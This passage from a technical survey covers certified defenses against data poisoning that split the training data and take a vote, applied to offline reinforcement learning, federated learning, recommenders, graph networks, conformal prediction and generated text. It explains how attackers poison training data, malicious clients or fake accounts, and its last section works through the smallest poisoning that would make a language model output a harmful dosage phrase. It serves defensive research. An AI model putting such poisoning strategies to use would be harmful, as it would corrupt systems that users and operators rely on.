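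To decide which actions are possible, the defender has to consider all the rivals together. Suppose 20 policies cast 10 votes for "forward", 9 for "wait" and 1 for "back", and the attacker can corrupt five of them. Five switched votes would put "back" ahead of "forward" by 6 to 5, if "forward" were its only rival. But "wait" has to lose votes too. If "back" loses ties, both rivals must fall to 5, which takes nine switches. In general, action *a* is possible only if

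∑ max [ *n*(*a*′) − *n*(*a*) − *r* + **1**(*a*′ < *a*), 0 ] ≤ *r*,

where the sum runs over all other actions *a*′, and *n* counts votes as before. Each term is the number of votes that one rival has to lose after *a* has gained *r*.

Wu and colleagues prove that this condition is exact for any single state. The full search can still be too pessimistic, because it allows the attacker to corrupt a different set of policies in every state. A real attacker has to produce all the changes with one poisoned training set, as a collective certificate assumes.

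The search also requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. For random environments, Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the possible results, which would make the bound probabilistic. Even in a deterministic environment, the number of runs can grow exponentially with their length.

### Pooling votes over time

In some states, the policies' votes are nearly tied, even though the policies agreed a moment earlier. An attacker can do a lot of damage by changing the action in only those states. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, one wrong move as the ball arrives can make the player miss it.

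COPA therefore has two more voting schemes, which add up the policies' votes over several recent states. One uses a fixed number of states. The other chooses the number at each step, up to a maximum, to get the largest average lead. Wang and Feizi's temporal aggregation is unrelated, since it splits the training data by date.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the schemes with six policies and two actions. In the current state, three policies choose each action, and the tie-breaking rule favours action 1.

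| Votes counted | Action 1 | Action 2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fixed window of seven states | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Chosen window, here eight states | 42 | 6 | 1 |

With the fixed window, a corrupted policy can move up to seven votes from action 1 to action 2. Two corrupted policies can reduce action 1's lead to 22 votes against 20 at worst, so it still wins. The certificate works like the one for finite aggregation, with policies in place of buckets.

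The chosen window has a larger lead but a smaller radius, because the attacker can also influence which window is chosen. If two corrupted policies always vote for action 2, the average lead over eight states shrinks to half a vote. In the current state alone, action 2 now leads by five votes to one, so the scheme switches to a window of one state and picks action 2.

Pooling also makes certification harder. For a fixed window, finding exactly which actions an attacker can force is NP-complete, so COPA uses a faster test that may include actions the attacker can't force. The resulting reward bound is still valid but may be lower than necessary. For the chosen window, nobody had an exact method for either guarantee when the paper appeared.

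A more practical drawback is that earlier votes can be out of date. If an agent has to brake suddenly, its policies' votes from a second ago may outweigh their current votes to brake.

### Results in two games and a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on Breakout, Freeway (a game about crossing a busy road) and Highway (a driving simulator). The table shows their results for 50 partitions and DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. The fixed window covered four states and the chosen window up to five. The radii are averages over the states in a run.

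| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, one policy trained on all the data | 12.00 | 97.60 | 28.90 |
| Reward, current state only | 10.95 | 60.25 | 29.05 |
| Reward, fixed window | 11.65 | 14.95 | 13.43 |
| Reward, chosen window | 11.90 | 45.00 | 22.51 |
| Mean radius, current state only | 16.78 | 2.07 | 7.16 |
| Mean radius, fixed window | 17.16 | 1.92 | 6.27 |
| Mean radius, chosen window | 16.88 | 1.55 | 6.32 |

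Pooling helped slightly on Freeway, where the right action is nearly always to keep going forward. On Breakout and Highway, it lowered both the reward and the mean radius. The Highway agent changed its action in about 56% of steps when it counted only current votes, but in 26% with the fixed window, so pooling probably made it react too slowly.

The mean radius can be high even when the radius is low at a few important states. Most states in Freeway are easy and the policies agree on them, but the agent's safety depends on the few moments when it has to stop for a car.

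More partitions generally gave larger radii. On Freeway, the mean radius for current votes rose from 9.90 with 30 partitions to 16.78 with 50. The learning algorithm mattered less, though C51, which predicts a distribution of future rewards instead of an average, reached 7.95 on Highway with 50 partitions.

Fifty policies can certify at most 25 changes, or 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in Freeway's dataset. Each policy learned from about 2,400 trajectories, which suggests that the data could have supported many more partitions. However, computation might have limited their number. With the chosen window, playing and certifying a Freeway run of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to play it with a single policy.

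The reward bounds cover much shorter runs of 400 steps on Freeway, 75 on Breakout and 30 on Highway. Over these lengths, 50 DQN policies voting on current states earned 4, 2 and 28.31 points respectively without poisoning. The Breakout bound can therefore only be two points, one or none. Freeway's bounds held against the largest attacks, and pooling raised them. Highway's result is the most useful in practice, because 30 steps is a full run.

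### Noise instead of partitions

In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) removed several of COPA's restrictions by using differential privacy, which limits how much any one trajectory can affect the result of training. At each training step, the defender caps each trajectory's contribution and adds random noise. A poisoned trajectory can now affect every policy, but only slightly.

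The reward guarantee extends Ma and colleagues' bound for differentially private learners. If *J* is the expected reward without poisoning and *b* the largest possible reward, the expected reward after poisoning is at least

*e*^(−*ε*) (*J* − *bδ*).

Here *ε* and *δ* measure how much the attack can change the outcome of training, and both grow with the number of poisoned trajectories. If *δ* is negligible, the agent is guaranteed to keep at least half its expected reward as long as *ε* is below 0.69. The bound doesn't require tree search, so it also covers full-length runs, environments with random events, and continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint.

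For single actions, the defender trains 50 noisy policies and uses their votes to estimate how likely each action is. Liu and colleagues compared this with their own run of COPA, which also used 50 policies. The table shows the noise levels at which the two methods earned similar rewards.

| Game | Method | Reward without poisoning | Mean radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
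| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

Liu and colleagues' largest radii are four to five times COPA's, but on Breakout their mean is only 15% higher. The advantage is greater against altered trajectories, which count as one change in their analysis and two in COPA's. However, they did not test COPA with more partitions, the usual way to raise its limit of 25. The mean radius they report for COPA is also lower than the original figure on Freeway and higher on Breakout, so the set-ups can't have been the same.

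The certified radius depends heavily on how the defender calculates the privacy loss. The Freeway figure of 58.7 uses Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the loss more tightly over many training steps. With the more common definition of differential privacy, the mean radius at the same noise level was 0.7.

The paper's abstract reports a much wider gap in reward guarantees. On Freeway, the new method guaranteed at least half the reward with 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages appear to refer to datasets of very different sizes. Seven percent of Liu and colleagues' 976 trajectories is about 70, while 0.008% of COPA's 121,892 is about 10. The new method therefore tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA, although the percentage it tolerates is about 900 times as high.

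It also gives a weaker kind of guarantee than COPA. COPA's certificates have no probability of error, while each action certificate here holds with 99.9% confidence, and the chance of error can add up over 2,000 steps. The reward guarantee is an average over the randomness of training, so a particular trained policy may do worse. It also treats 500 test games as independent, although they come from only 50 policies playing ten games each. Treating the policies as the independent samples instead would raise the allowance for sampling error from about 9% of the largest possible reward to about 28%.

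Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defense on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Without poisoning, policies trained with noise earned an average of 87.0, compared with 96.5 for those trained without it. When the attacker reversed the sign of every reward in 10% of the trajectories, the average fell to 68.5, well above the certified lower bound of 48.8. With 20% of the trajectories poisoned, the average was 61.0 and the bound was 23.2. Stronger attacks may bring the average closer to the bound.

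### Other work on poisoned policies

Some environments are hard to poison even without a defense. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies attackers who change only the rewards, in environments where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. It solves an optimization problem to determine whether an attacker can force a chosen policy with little poisoning relative to the length of training. This test also predicted the success of attacks in more realistic environments that the paper approximated as linear. A defender can use the test to judge how exposed a task is, but it doesn't certify a trained policy.

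*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) instead makes learning from corrupted recordings more robust. It proves bounds on the learner's performance with a limited number of samples, and its method outperforms several standard algorithms on poisoned benchmark data. It does not give each action a certified radius.

COPA and its successor both assume that nobody interferes with the agent after training. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead considers an attacker who distorts what a trained agent observes. A defender who faces both threats would need a certificate that covers both, as PECAN's does for image and malware classifiers.

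## Federated learning, recommenders and graphs

COPA hashes whole trajectories because an attacker who controls one can change every step in it. Similarly, a hijacked phone in federated learning can corrupt everything it contributes to training, and a fake account in a recommender system can rate every film in a catalogue. The defender therefore splits the data by phone or account, and the certificate is stated in terms of the number of corrupted phones or accounts instead of samples.

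In a graph, such as a set of papers linked by citations, the attacker may control only the labels or only the links. The defender can then split only the part the attacker controls among the models and give every model all of the remaining data.

| Setting | What the defender splits | What counts as one unit of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Devices, each with all its data | One malicious device |
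| Recommender systems | Users, each with all their ratings | One fake user |
| Graphs with untrusted labels | Labels | One flipped label |
| Graphs with untrusted links | Links | One added or removed link |

### How one client can ruin a shared model

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays on its owners' devices, known as clients. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients, and each client trains it further on its own data. The server then combines the changes the clients send back, usually by federated averaging. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction on Android keyboards.

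An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its data, or skip the training and send back any change to the model. A large enough change dominates the average, so a single malicious client can steer the shared model wherever the attacker wants.

Robust rules for combining clients' changes to the model, such as taking the median for each weight, limit how far malicious clients can move it. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, point out that these rules don't guarantee any individual prediction. A certificate that covers a limited number of poisoned samples doesn't help either, because one client can poison any number of its own samples.

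### Random groups of clients

Cao, Jia and Gong's defense applies bagging to clients instead of samples. The server draws *N* random groups of *m* clients from the *n* clients, trains a separate model with each group, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Any federated learning method can serve as the base learner.

A random group contains none of the *r* malicious clients with probability C(*n* − *r*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*). In the worst case, every other group switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, as with altered samples in bagging. The prediction therefore holds as long as

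Δ > 2 [1 − C(*n* − *r*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)],

where Δ is the gap between the two classes' probabilities. The formula keeps *n* fixed, so it fits an attacker who takes over existing clients better than one who adds new ones.

In the main experiment, 1,000 clients shared the MNIST training images, about 60 each, and the server trained 500 models, each on a group of ten clients. The ensemble certified 88% of the test images against 20 malicious clients. With that many malicious clients, about 18% of all possible groups contain at least one. Cao and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every vote not cast for the winner went to the runner-up, so the winner needs more than 68% of the votes after an allowance for sampling error.

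The certified fraction reached zero at 61 malicious clients. With these settings, even a unanimous vote of 500 models can certify a prediction against at most 60, so better models would not have helped. Without sampling error, the limit would be 66. Smaller groups would raise the limit further, but each model would learn from less data.

The second dataset contains motion-sensor readings from the smartphones of 30 people, and the task is to recognize activities such as walking or sitting. Thirty clients form only 435 pairs, so Cao and colleagues trained a model on every pair and counted the votes exactly. The ensemble could still certify some predictions against 8 malicious clients, more than a quarter of the total. However, every phone had to help train 29 models.

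Clients' data usually differ, which makes the models less accurate. Cao and colleagues simulated these differences by sending most images of each digit to one tenth of the clients. When they sent 90% of each digit's images this way, the ensemble still certified 83% of the test images against 10 malicious clients.

### Disjoint groups of clients

A year later, *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with disjoint groups. The server assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, and the certified radius follows the same formula as in deep partition aggregation. A malicious client counts as one change because its ID stays the same whatever data or updates it sends, whereas an altered image counts as two.

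With 500 groups averaging two clients each, the disjoint version certified 81% of MNIST test images against 100 malicious clients out of 1,000. That figure seems to be for clients with similar mixes of digits, because an experiment with more uneven data certified 74% at the same attack size.

Those 100 clients hold about 6,000 images. Altering all those images would produce a symmetric difference of 12,000, but splitting the data image by image can certify a difference of at most 1,500, even with 3,000 partitions. Splitting by client can certify against far more poisoned images, as long as they are concentrated in few clients.

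*FLCert* also compares the disjoint groups with random ones of the same average size. With 500 groups, a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against up to 250 malicious clients if the groups are disjoint and about 270 if they are random. Random groups therefore certify more images against very large attacks, but fewer against small ones because the defender has to allow for sampling error.

In small systems, the random version can train too few models to overcome sampling error. For CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues divided the images among 100 clients and trained 20 models. Even if all 20 agree on an image, the lower bound on the winning label's probability is only about 45%, so the algorithm always abstains. On the activity data, the method failed with 15 models for the same reason. Training 500 models fixed the problem, but each phone then had to do about 33 times as much work.

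The certified fraction also depends on the base learner. FLTrust, which checks the clients' updates against a small clean dataset on the server, had the highest certified fractions against small attacks. Krum did worst because it keeps only one client's update in each round and so wastes the other clients' data.

### What the clients and the server pay

The main burden on a phone is the number of training rounds it joins. When one model trains for 1,000 rounds with a random tenth of the clients in each round, each client joins about 100 rounds. With disjoint groups, each client can join every round of its own group's training, and 100 rounds are enough because a small group's data is quicker to fit. At 100 rounds per client, the disjoint version certified 73% of the images in the uneven MNIST experiment against 100 malicious clients, and more rounds raised this only to 74%.

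With random groups, a client belongs to *mN*/*n* groups on average, and its workload grows in proportion to that number. In the 2021 experiment on MNIST, each client belonged to five groups on average. The later experiments used smaller groups, which reduced the average to one.

Prediction takes more storage and computation because it requires storing and running 500 models. A keyboard that predicts words on the phone itself would need room for all of them. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel.

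The disjoint version also needs repeatable training, which is harder across thousands of phones than on one computer. Cao and colleagues fix the random seed, but in a real system the result may also depend on which phones are online in each round. The proof covers a deployed ensemble only if any group the attack didn't reach would have gone through the same rounds without the attack.

### Groups that depend on the clients

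Nakada and colleagues replace hashed groups with mixed ones, which depend on what the clients send. The server has every client train for one pass over its data, clusters the updates to guess which clients have similar data, and forms each group from one client per cluster.

With 100 clients holding 50 MNIST images each, mixed groups kept the certified fraction above 80% against up to five malicious clients, compared with two for hashed groups. The standard deviation between runs reached about ten percentage points with hashed groups, ten times as much as with mixed groups.

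These numbers hold only if the attacker can't influence the clustering. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can manipulate its first update to join a different cluster. Because the server computes the clusters from everyone's updates, one false update could also move honest clients to other clusters. The proof for disjoint partitions assumes that this can't happen.

The clustering can go wrong even without an attacker. On Fashion-MNIST, it produced 25 groups instead of 20 in one of ten trials at two of the four data sizes. The certified fractions are therefore valid only if the server forms the groups before any client turns malicious, or if it gets its information about the clients from a source the attacker can't change.

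### How many accounts can an attacker open?

All these certificates measure an attack by the number of malicious clients, but Cao and colleagues note that a single powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones. The proofs don't limit how many fake clients an attacker can register, so the guarantee is only as good as the server's checks on new accounts.

With 500 disjoint groups, an attacker must reach 250 of them to overturn a unanimous vote. This takes about 350 registrations if new accounts land in random groups, but only 250 if the attacker can choose the IDs.

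This limit does not depend on the number of honest users. In *FLCert*, Cao and colleagues also use 500 groups for a dataset of posts by 80,000 Reddit users, which puts about 160 users in each group. With federated averaging, one fake member can still corrupt a group's model, so an attacker could overturn any vote with fake accounts equal to less than 0.5% of the users. More groups would raise the limit, and a system with that many users can probably support them.

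### Fake users in a recommender system

A recommender system learns from a table of ratings, with one row per user and one column per item, and suggests new items to each user. Anyone who opens an account can add a row. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with a limited number of fake users, each of whom can give any rating to any number of items. In MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of about 100,000 film ratings, one fake user who rates all 1,682 films adds as many ratings as 16 average users.

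Recommendation accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of fake users. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello (2024) added fake users who chose items at random, followed popular or unpopular items, or kept to one genre. Ranking accuracy stayed fairly stable, but the measured similarity of the recommended lists to the original ones often fell almost to zero.

PORE guarantees that, under attack, at least a certain number of items from a chosen set will still appear in a user's recommendation list. If the set is the list the user would get without an attack, this number is a lower bound on how many of those recommendations survive. If it is a set of items the user likes, the guarantee gives a lower bound on the quality of the list.

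The method trains each base recommender on the complete rows of a random subset of users. By default, each base recommender suggests one item to every user in its subset, and each user's final list contains the ten items suggested to that user most often.

### Why a list needs its own proof

An attacker only has to lift one rival class above the winner to change a classifier's prediction, but pushing several items out of a recommendation list requires lifting several rivals and dividing the corrupted votes among them.

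Suppose the list has three places and the base recommenders vote as follows for one user.

| Film | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The list is A, B and C. The fake users add 19 votes, which the attacker can distribute freely. If the defender checks each film separately, only A is guaranteed to stay, because 19 extra votes would lift D to 29, above both B and C. But D can take only one place. To remove both B and C, the attacker would have to lift D and E to at least 25 votes each, which would take 32 extra votes. At least two of the three films therefore stay in the list.

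The general argument is similar. If fewer than *q* of the protected items remain in a list of length *L*, at least *L* − *q* + 1 other items must have entered it. Each of these needs at least as many votes as the protected item in *q*th place. A simple form of the condition for *q* items to survive is therefore

*v* > (*V* + *F*) / (*L* − *q* + 1),

where *v* is the number of votes for the protected item in *q*th place, *V* is the total for the *L* − *q* + 1 strongest other items, and *F* is the number of votes the fake users can add. For *q* = 2 in the example, the right-hand side is (18 + 19)/2 = 18.5, well below B's 25 votes. The full theorem also considers smaller sets of rivals, and replaces the vote counts with confidence bounds.

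### Results on film ratings

Jia and colleagues found that voting reduces recommendation accuracy only slightly. The table shows precision without an attack. Precision is the share of the ten recommended films that appear among the user's held-out ratings. Each base recommender was trained on 300 users for MovieLens-100k and 1,000 for MovieLens-1M.

| Dataset | Users | Base method | One recommender trained on all users | Ensemble |
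|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | Item similarity | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | Bayesian personalized ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | Item similarity | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | Bayesian personalized ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The subsets are large, which helps accuracy but limits the certificate. In the certification experiments on MovieLens-100k, each base recommender trained on 200 of the 943 users, so one fake user would enter about a fifth of the subsets. That user can add about 27 votes for every 100 from clean subsets. On MovieLens-1M, with 500 of 6,040 users in each subset, two fake users can add the 19 votes in the example.

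With these figures, the theorem can guarantee a film a place in a user's list of ten against at most 10 fake users on MovieLens-100k and 27 on MovieLens-1M, even if every base recommender suggests that film. Real votes are more scattered, so most guarantees hold against fewer fake users. Smaller subsets would raise these limits with some loss of accuracy.

PORE's joint proof makes a large difference within this range. Jia and colleagues also adapted the bagging certificate, which checks one item at a time. On MovieLens-10M, the adapted certificate's guaranteed precision fell to zero with a single fake user, while PORE still gave a useful guarantee.

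PORE usually needs many base recommenders, because each one serves only the users in its subset. The experiments on the two smaller datasets used 100,000 base recommenders, so a user in MovieLens-100k received votes from about 21,000. For MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 to save time.

The guarantee doesn't stop a seller from promoting one product. If eight of the ten recommendations are certain to survive, the seller may still choose the other two. Jia and colleagues leave this attack to future work. A guarantee against it would require an upper bound on how many users see the promoted product.

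The defender also has to compute the certificate from a clean table of ratings. Starting from a poisoned table would require a theorem that covers removing users, and PORE's theorem covers only adding them.

### Splitting only the untrusted part of a graph

In a citation network, each node is a paper, each edge links two papers, and a node's label is its field of research. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a paper from its own features and those of the papers around it. Splitting the papers into separate sets would cut many of the links between them, so partitioning has to work differently.

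Gosch and colleagues generalize deep partition aggregation by dividing the dataset into trusted objects and untrusted objects, which an attacker might change. Each base model trains on all the trusted objects and one partition of the untrusted ones. Because an object's hash does not depend on the other untrusted objects, a poisoned object affects only its own partitions, even if the objects are not statistically independent.

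If the labels are untrusted, every model gets the whole graph and a share of the labels. The hash of a paper's features determines which model gets its label. If the edges are untrusted, every model gets all the papers and labels but only a share of the edges. The hash for an edge combines the features of the two papers in both orders, so their order doesn't matter. Rewiring an edge counts as two changes.

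The certificate requires clean features, since both hashes depend on them. An attacker who could change a paper's features could move its label and all its edges to other partitions.

### Too few labels and too few edges

The partition proof extends easily to graph neural networks (GNNs), but the ensemble is much less accurate than a single model. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers in seven fields, with 7,981 edges and 843 training labels. With 80 partitions, each model gets about ten labels, and the ensemble's accuracy drops to around 40%, compared with 79% for one GNN trained on everything. Beyond 100 partitions, some models would get no labels.

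Splitting the edges into 30 partitions gives each model about 266 edges, which leaves more than 80% of the papers without neighbours. At about this point, the ensemble's clean accuracy falls below that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that classifies each paper from its features alone. The MLP is 74% accurate on Cora-ML, and no attack on the edges can change its predictions because it ignores them. An edge certificate is therefore useful only where its certified fraction exceeds the MLP's accuracy.

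That leaves little room for the edges to improve accuracy. On CiteSeer, another citation network, the MLP is 70% accurate and a standard GNN trained on the whole graph is only 67% accurate, so that GNN gains nothing from the edges even before partitioning.

An earlier partition certificate fails this test. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) covers attackers who add, remove or change edges, nodes and node features in any combination. In its edge-based version, an attack on a node counts as changing all its edges, because those edges may be spread over many partitions. With 60 partitions, it cannot guarantee anything against an attacker who adds a single node with more than 30 edges.

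Li and colleagues report much larger certificates than earlier methods gave. But when Gosch and colleagues tested the node-based version with 60 partitions against edge attacks, its certified fraction was below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset they tried.

### Filling in the missing labels

Gosch and colleagues restore accuracy by having each model generate extra training data from its own partition. They do this in two steps for labels.

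The first step, co-training, spreads the known labels along the edges. Each paper has a score for every field, and the method repeatedly updates the table of scores *S* by

*S* ← *α* *A* *S* + (1 − *α*) *Y*,

where *Y* contains the known labels, *A* is the normalized table of edges, and *α* is 0.9. A paper's new scores come mostly from its neighbours, with a constant pull towards its own label if it has one. The papers with the highest scores, up to 50 per field, then receive provisional labels.

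The second step, self-training, trains a GNN on the real and provisional labels and adds its most confident predictions as labels. This order works best because spreading labels requires no training, while a GNN trained on ten labels predicts poorly.

A flipped label may produce many wrong provisional labels, but only within its own partition, so it still affects only one vote. The two steps bring clean accuracy back to roughly 70% to 80%, and certified fractions fall more slowly as the attack grows.

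Gosch and colleagues compared partitioning with Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact certificate for very wide networks, using a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of the labels flipped, partitioning certified 66.5% of the test papers and the exact certificate 68.7%. With 10% flipped, partitioning certified 36.2% and the exact certificate 32.6%. The 66.5% figure varied by almost 18 percentage points between runs, so the two methods are about level. Partitioning also works on graphs far too large for the exact method, including one with 169,343 papers.

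### Filling in the missing edges

For edge attacks, each model learns from its few remaining edges, then links pairs of papers that it confidently assigns to the same field. A second GNN trains on the enlarged graph. In tests with three types of GNN, this raised clean accuracy to about 76%. It also let Gosch and colleagues use 800 partitions, which can certify predictions against up to 400 changed edges.

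With 800 partitions, however, each model for Cora-ML starts with only about ten real edges. Nearly all its other edges are predicted from features and labels, which this attacker can't change. The improvement over the MLP may therefore come more from the self-training than from the citations. Gosch and colleagues compare their method with a plain MLP. A better comparison would be a model that creates its links in the same way but starts with no real edges, since it would also be immune to edge attacks.

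Both methods assume that linked papers usually belong to the same field. In experiments on artificial graphs, they began to help when at least 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and they worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a related citation network, 81% of the edges join nodes of the same class. In a network where most links join different classes, the added labels and edges would mostly be wrong.

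Adding edges also takes a lot of computation on large graphs. For the graph with 169,343 papers, training one model took 68 seconds when the method added as many edges as the original graph contains. On the smaller graphs, the method added up to 20 times the original number of edges, and a useful certificate needs hundreds of models.

### Attacks on labels and edges together

If the attacker can change both labels and edges, the defender has to split both, so each model trains on few labels and few edges. The certificate holds as long as the number of flipped labels plus the number of changed edges stays within the usual radius.

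On the smaller citation networks, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten partitions, which limits any certificate to five changes. Filling in labels and edges raised clean accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points, but the ensembles certified hardly any predictions against even one poisoned label or edge.

PubMed, with 19,717 papers and only three fields, allows more partitions. With 200 partitions, each model still gets about 30 labels and 220 edges, and filling in the rest improved the certified fraction substantially. But clean accuracy under the joint defense was about 67%, compared with about 80% when the defender protected only the labels.

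## Prediction sets and generated text

When a model outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, an attacker can do harm by adding or removing a label. When a model writes a sentence, one changed word can change every word after it. Splitting the data and voting still works in both cases, but the proof has to cover these additional attacks.

### Sets that contain the true label

Conformal prediction turns a classifier into one that outputs a set of labels. The set contains the true label with a probability the defender chooses, say 90%. A clear photograph of a cat might get {cat}, and a blurred one {cat, dog, frog}.

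The defender keeps some labeled images, called the calibration set, out of training. A score function measures how well a label fits an image, for example by the probability that a classifier assigns to the label. The defender computes the score of the true label for each calibration image and picks a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. With 1,000 calibration images, this is roughly the 100th lowest score. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score reaches the threshold. These sets contain the true label for about 90% of new images on average, which is not a guarantee for any particular image.

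An attacker can change the scores by poisoning the training data, or the threshold by poisoning the calibration data. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) note that poisoning only the training data cannot break the average guarantee if the attacker doesn't know the calibration images, because the defender sets the threshold after training. The attacker can still make the sets too large to be useful, or remove the true label from one image's set.

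A prediction set is coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no attack can add one. The attacker has one budget for the training data and another for the calibration data. Both budgets limit the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned data, except that a flipped label counts as one change instead of two.

### Splitting both datasets

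To limit training poison, the defender hashes the training images into partitions, trains a classifier on each, and bases a label's score on its share *π* of the votes. Scholten and Günnemann found that using the share itself as the score made the sets too large. A likely reason is that many labels get no votes at all, so if the threshold falls to zero, every label enters the set. They therefore use the score

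*s*(*x*, *y*) = *e*^*π*(*y*) / ∑ *e*^*π*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all classes *c*. A label without votes now scores lower when the classifiers agree on another label than when they are divided.

A poisoned training image can change one classifier's vote on the new image and on every calibration image, so it can change both the scores and the threshold. The certificate therefore computes the highest and lowest score each label could have after *r* votes change, then uses the calibration images' scores to compute the highest and lowest possible thresholds. A label is certain to stay in the set if its lowest possible score reaches the highest possible threshold, and certain to stay out if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible threshold. These bounds are pessimistic because they allow the attacker to corrupt different classifiers for different calibration images.

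To limit the effect of poisoned calibration data, the defender also hashes the calibration images into partitions and computes a separate threshold from each. This gives several prediction sets for the same image, and the final set keeps the labels that appear in enough of them. With 22 partitions and a target of 90%, a label must appear in at least 18 sets. Inserting or removing one calibration image can change only one of the 22 sets, so a label that appears in all of them stays in the final set after up to four such changes, and a label that appears in none stays out after up to 17.

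The proof that the final set still contains the true label 90% of the time has a gap, because it treats the 22 sets as independent when they all apply to the same test image. In effect, the true label has to reach the 18th lowest of 22 thresholds, which is stricter than a typical one. With only nine images per partition and no tied scores, each set would contain the true label 90% of the time, but the final set would contain it only about 84% of the time. Larger partitions make the thresholds more alike, and in the experiments coverage stayed close to the 90% target.

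### Results for prediction sets

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%.

| Data the attacker can poison | Partitions | Poisoned samples | Sets certain not to lose a label | Average set size | Sets containing the true label, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 4 | over 93% | 0.94 | 90.2% |
| Training | 100 | 4 | over 34% | 3.18 | 90.7% |
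| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3 in each | over 31% | 3.41 | 92% |

An average size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the sets are empty. An empty set counts as coverage reliable because it has no labels to lose. The calibration vote protects even better against added labels, as expected from the 18-of-22 rule. With 15 poisoned calibration images, over 87% of the sets were guaranteed not to gain labels.

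Ordinary conformal prediction already limits the effect of poisoned calibration data. Four poisoned images among 1,000 can move the threshold by only about four places in the ranking of scores. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) derives the general limit for models that predict a number and output an interval. With plenty of data and 5% of the calibration samples poisoned, an interval meant to contain 90% of clean values could contain anywhere from 89.5% to 94.7% of them. If 10% are poisoned, the attacker can make the interval arbitrarily long. Comparing the calibration vote with this simple bound would show how much the vote adds.

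Poisoned training data is harder to defend against than poisoned calibration data, because splitting the training data weakens the classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, splitting the training data into ten partitions reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average prediction set grew to more than 42 labels. Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet reduced the average to about 18 labels, even with 100 partitions, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Splitting only the calibration data does not weaken the classifier, and the average set on CIFAR-100 stayed below four labels with up to 26 partitions.

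### Stability and validity

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. An ensemble can vote on every token, but the usual certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the third token, the input every model uses to vote on the tenth also changes, so the original vote margin no longer guarantees the tenth token.

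Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees for generated text. Stability means that no attack within the budget changes the output. Validity means that no attack within the budget produces a specified harmful output.

The stability radius of a passage is the smallest radius of any of its tokens. If the attack is within that radius, the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second token after the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. A passage of four tokens with radii of 9, 7, 2 and 8 therefore has a radius of 2.

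Stability is often stricter than necessary, because it treats "Take two tablets" and "You should take two tablets" as different outputs even though a patient can safely follow either. For validity, the defender picks a harmful phrase and gives the models the prompt followed by the beginning of that phrase. The certificate then gives the number of votes an attacker would need to make the phrase's next token win. To produce the whole phrase, the attacker has to win the vote on every token, so the hardest token determines the necessary budget. Ghitu and Wicker instead use the smallest radius over the tokens, which is sound but can understate the protection.

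This guarantee covers only the exact phrase at the start of a response. The defender has to separately check paraphrases and the same phrase after a different opening.

### Targeted partition aggregation

The standard certificate bounds the number of changed votes that would let any rival win. Validity requires the number that would let one particular token win. Ghitu and Wicker compute it with targeted partition aggregation, which follows the attacker's most efficient strategy:

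1. Count the votes, and rank the other tokens from most to fewest.
2. Move votes from the leading token to the target until the leader is level with the next token.
3. Take votes from the tied leaders in turn until they are level with the token below them, and repeat with the larger group.
4. Stop as soon as the target has more votes than every other token. The number of votes moved is the smallest attack that could produce the target.

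Suppose 20 models vote on the missing word in "Take … tablets", where "ten" would be a dangerous dose.

| Votes moved to "ten" | two | three | ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

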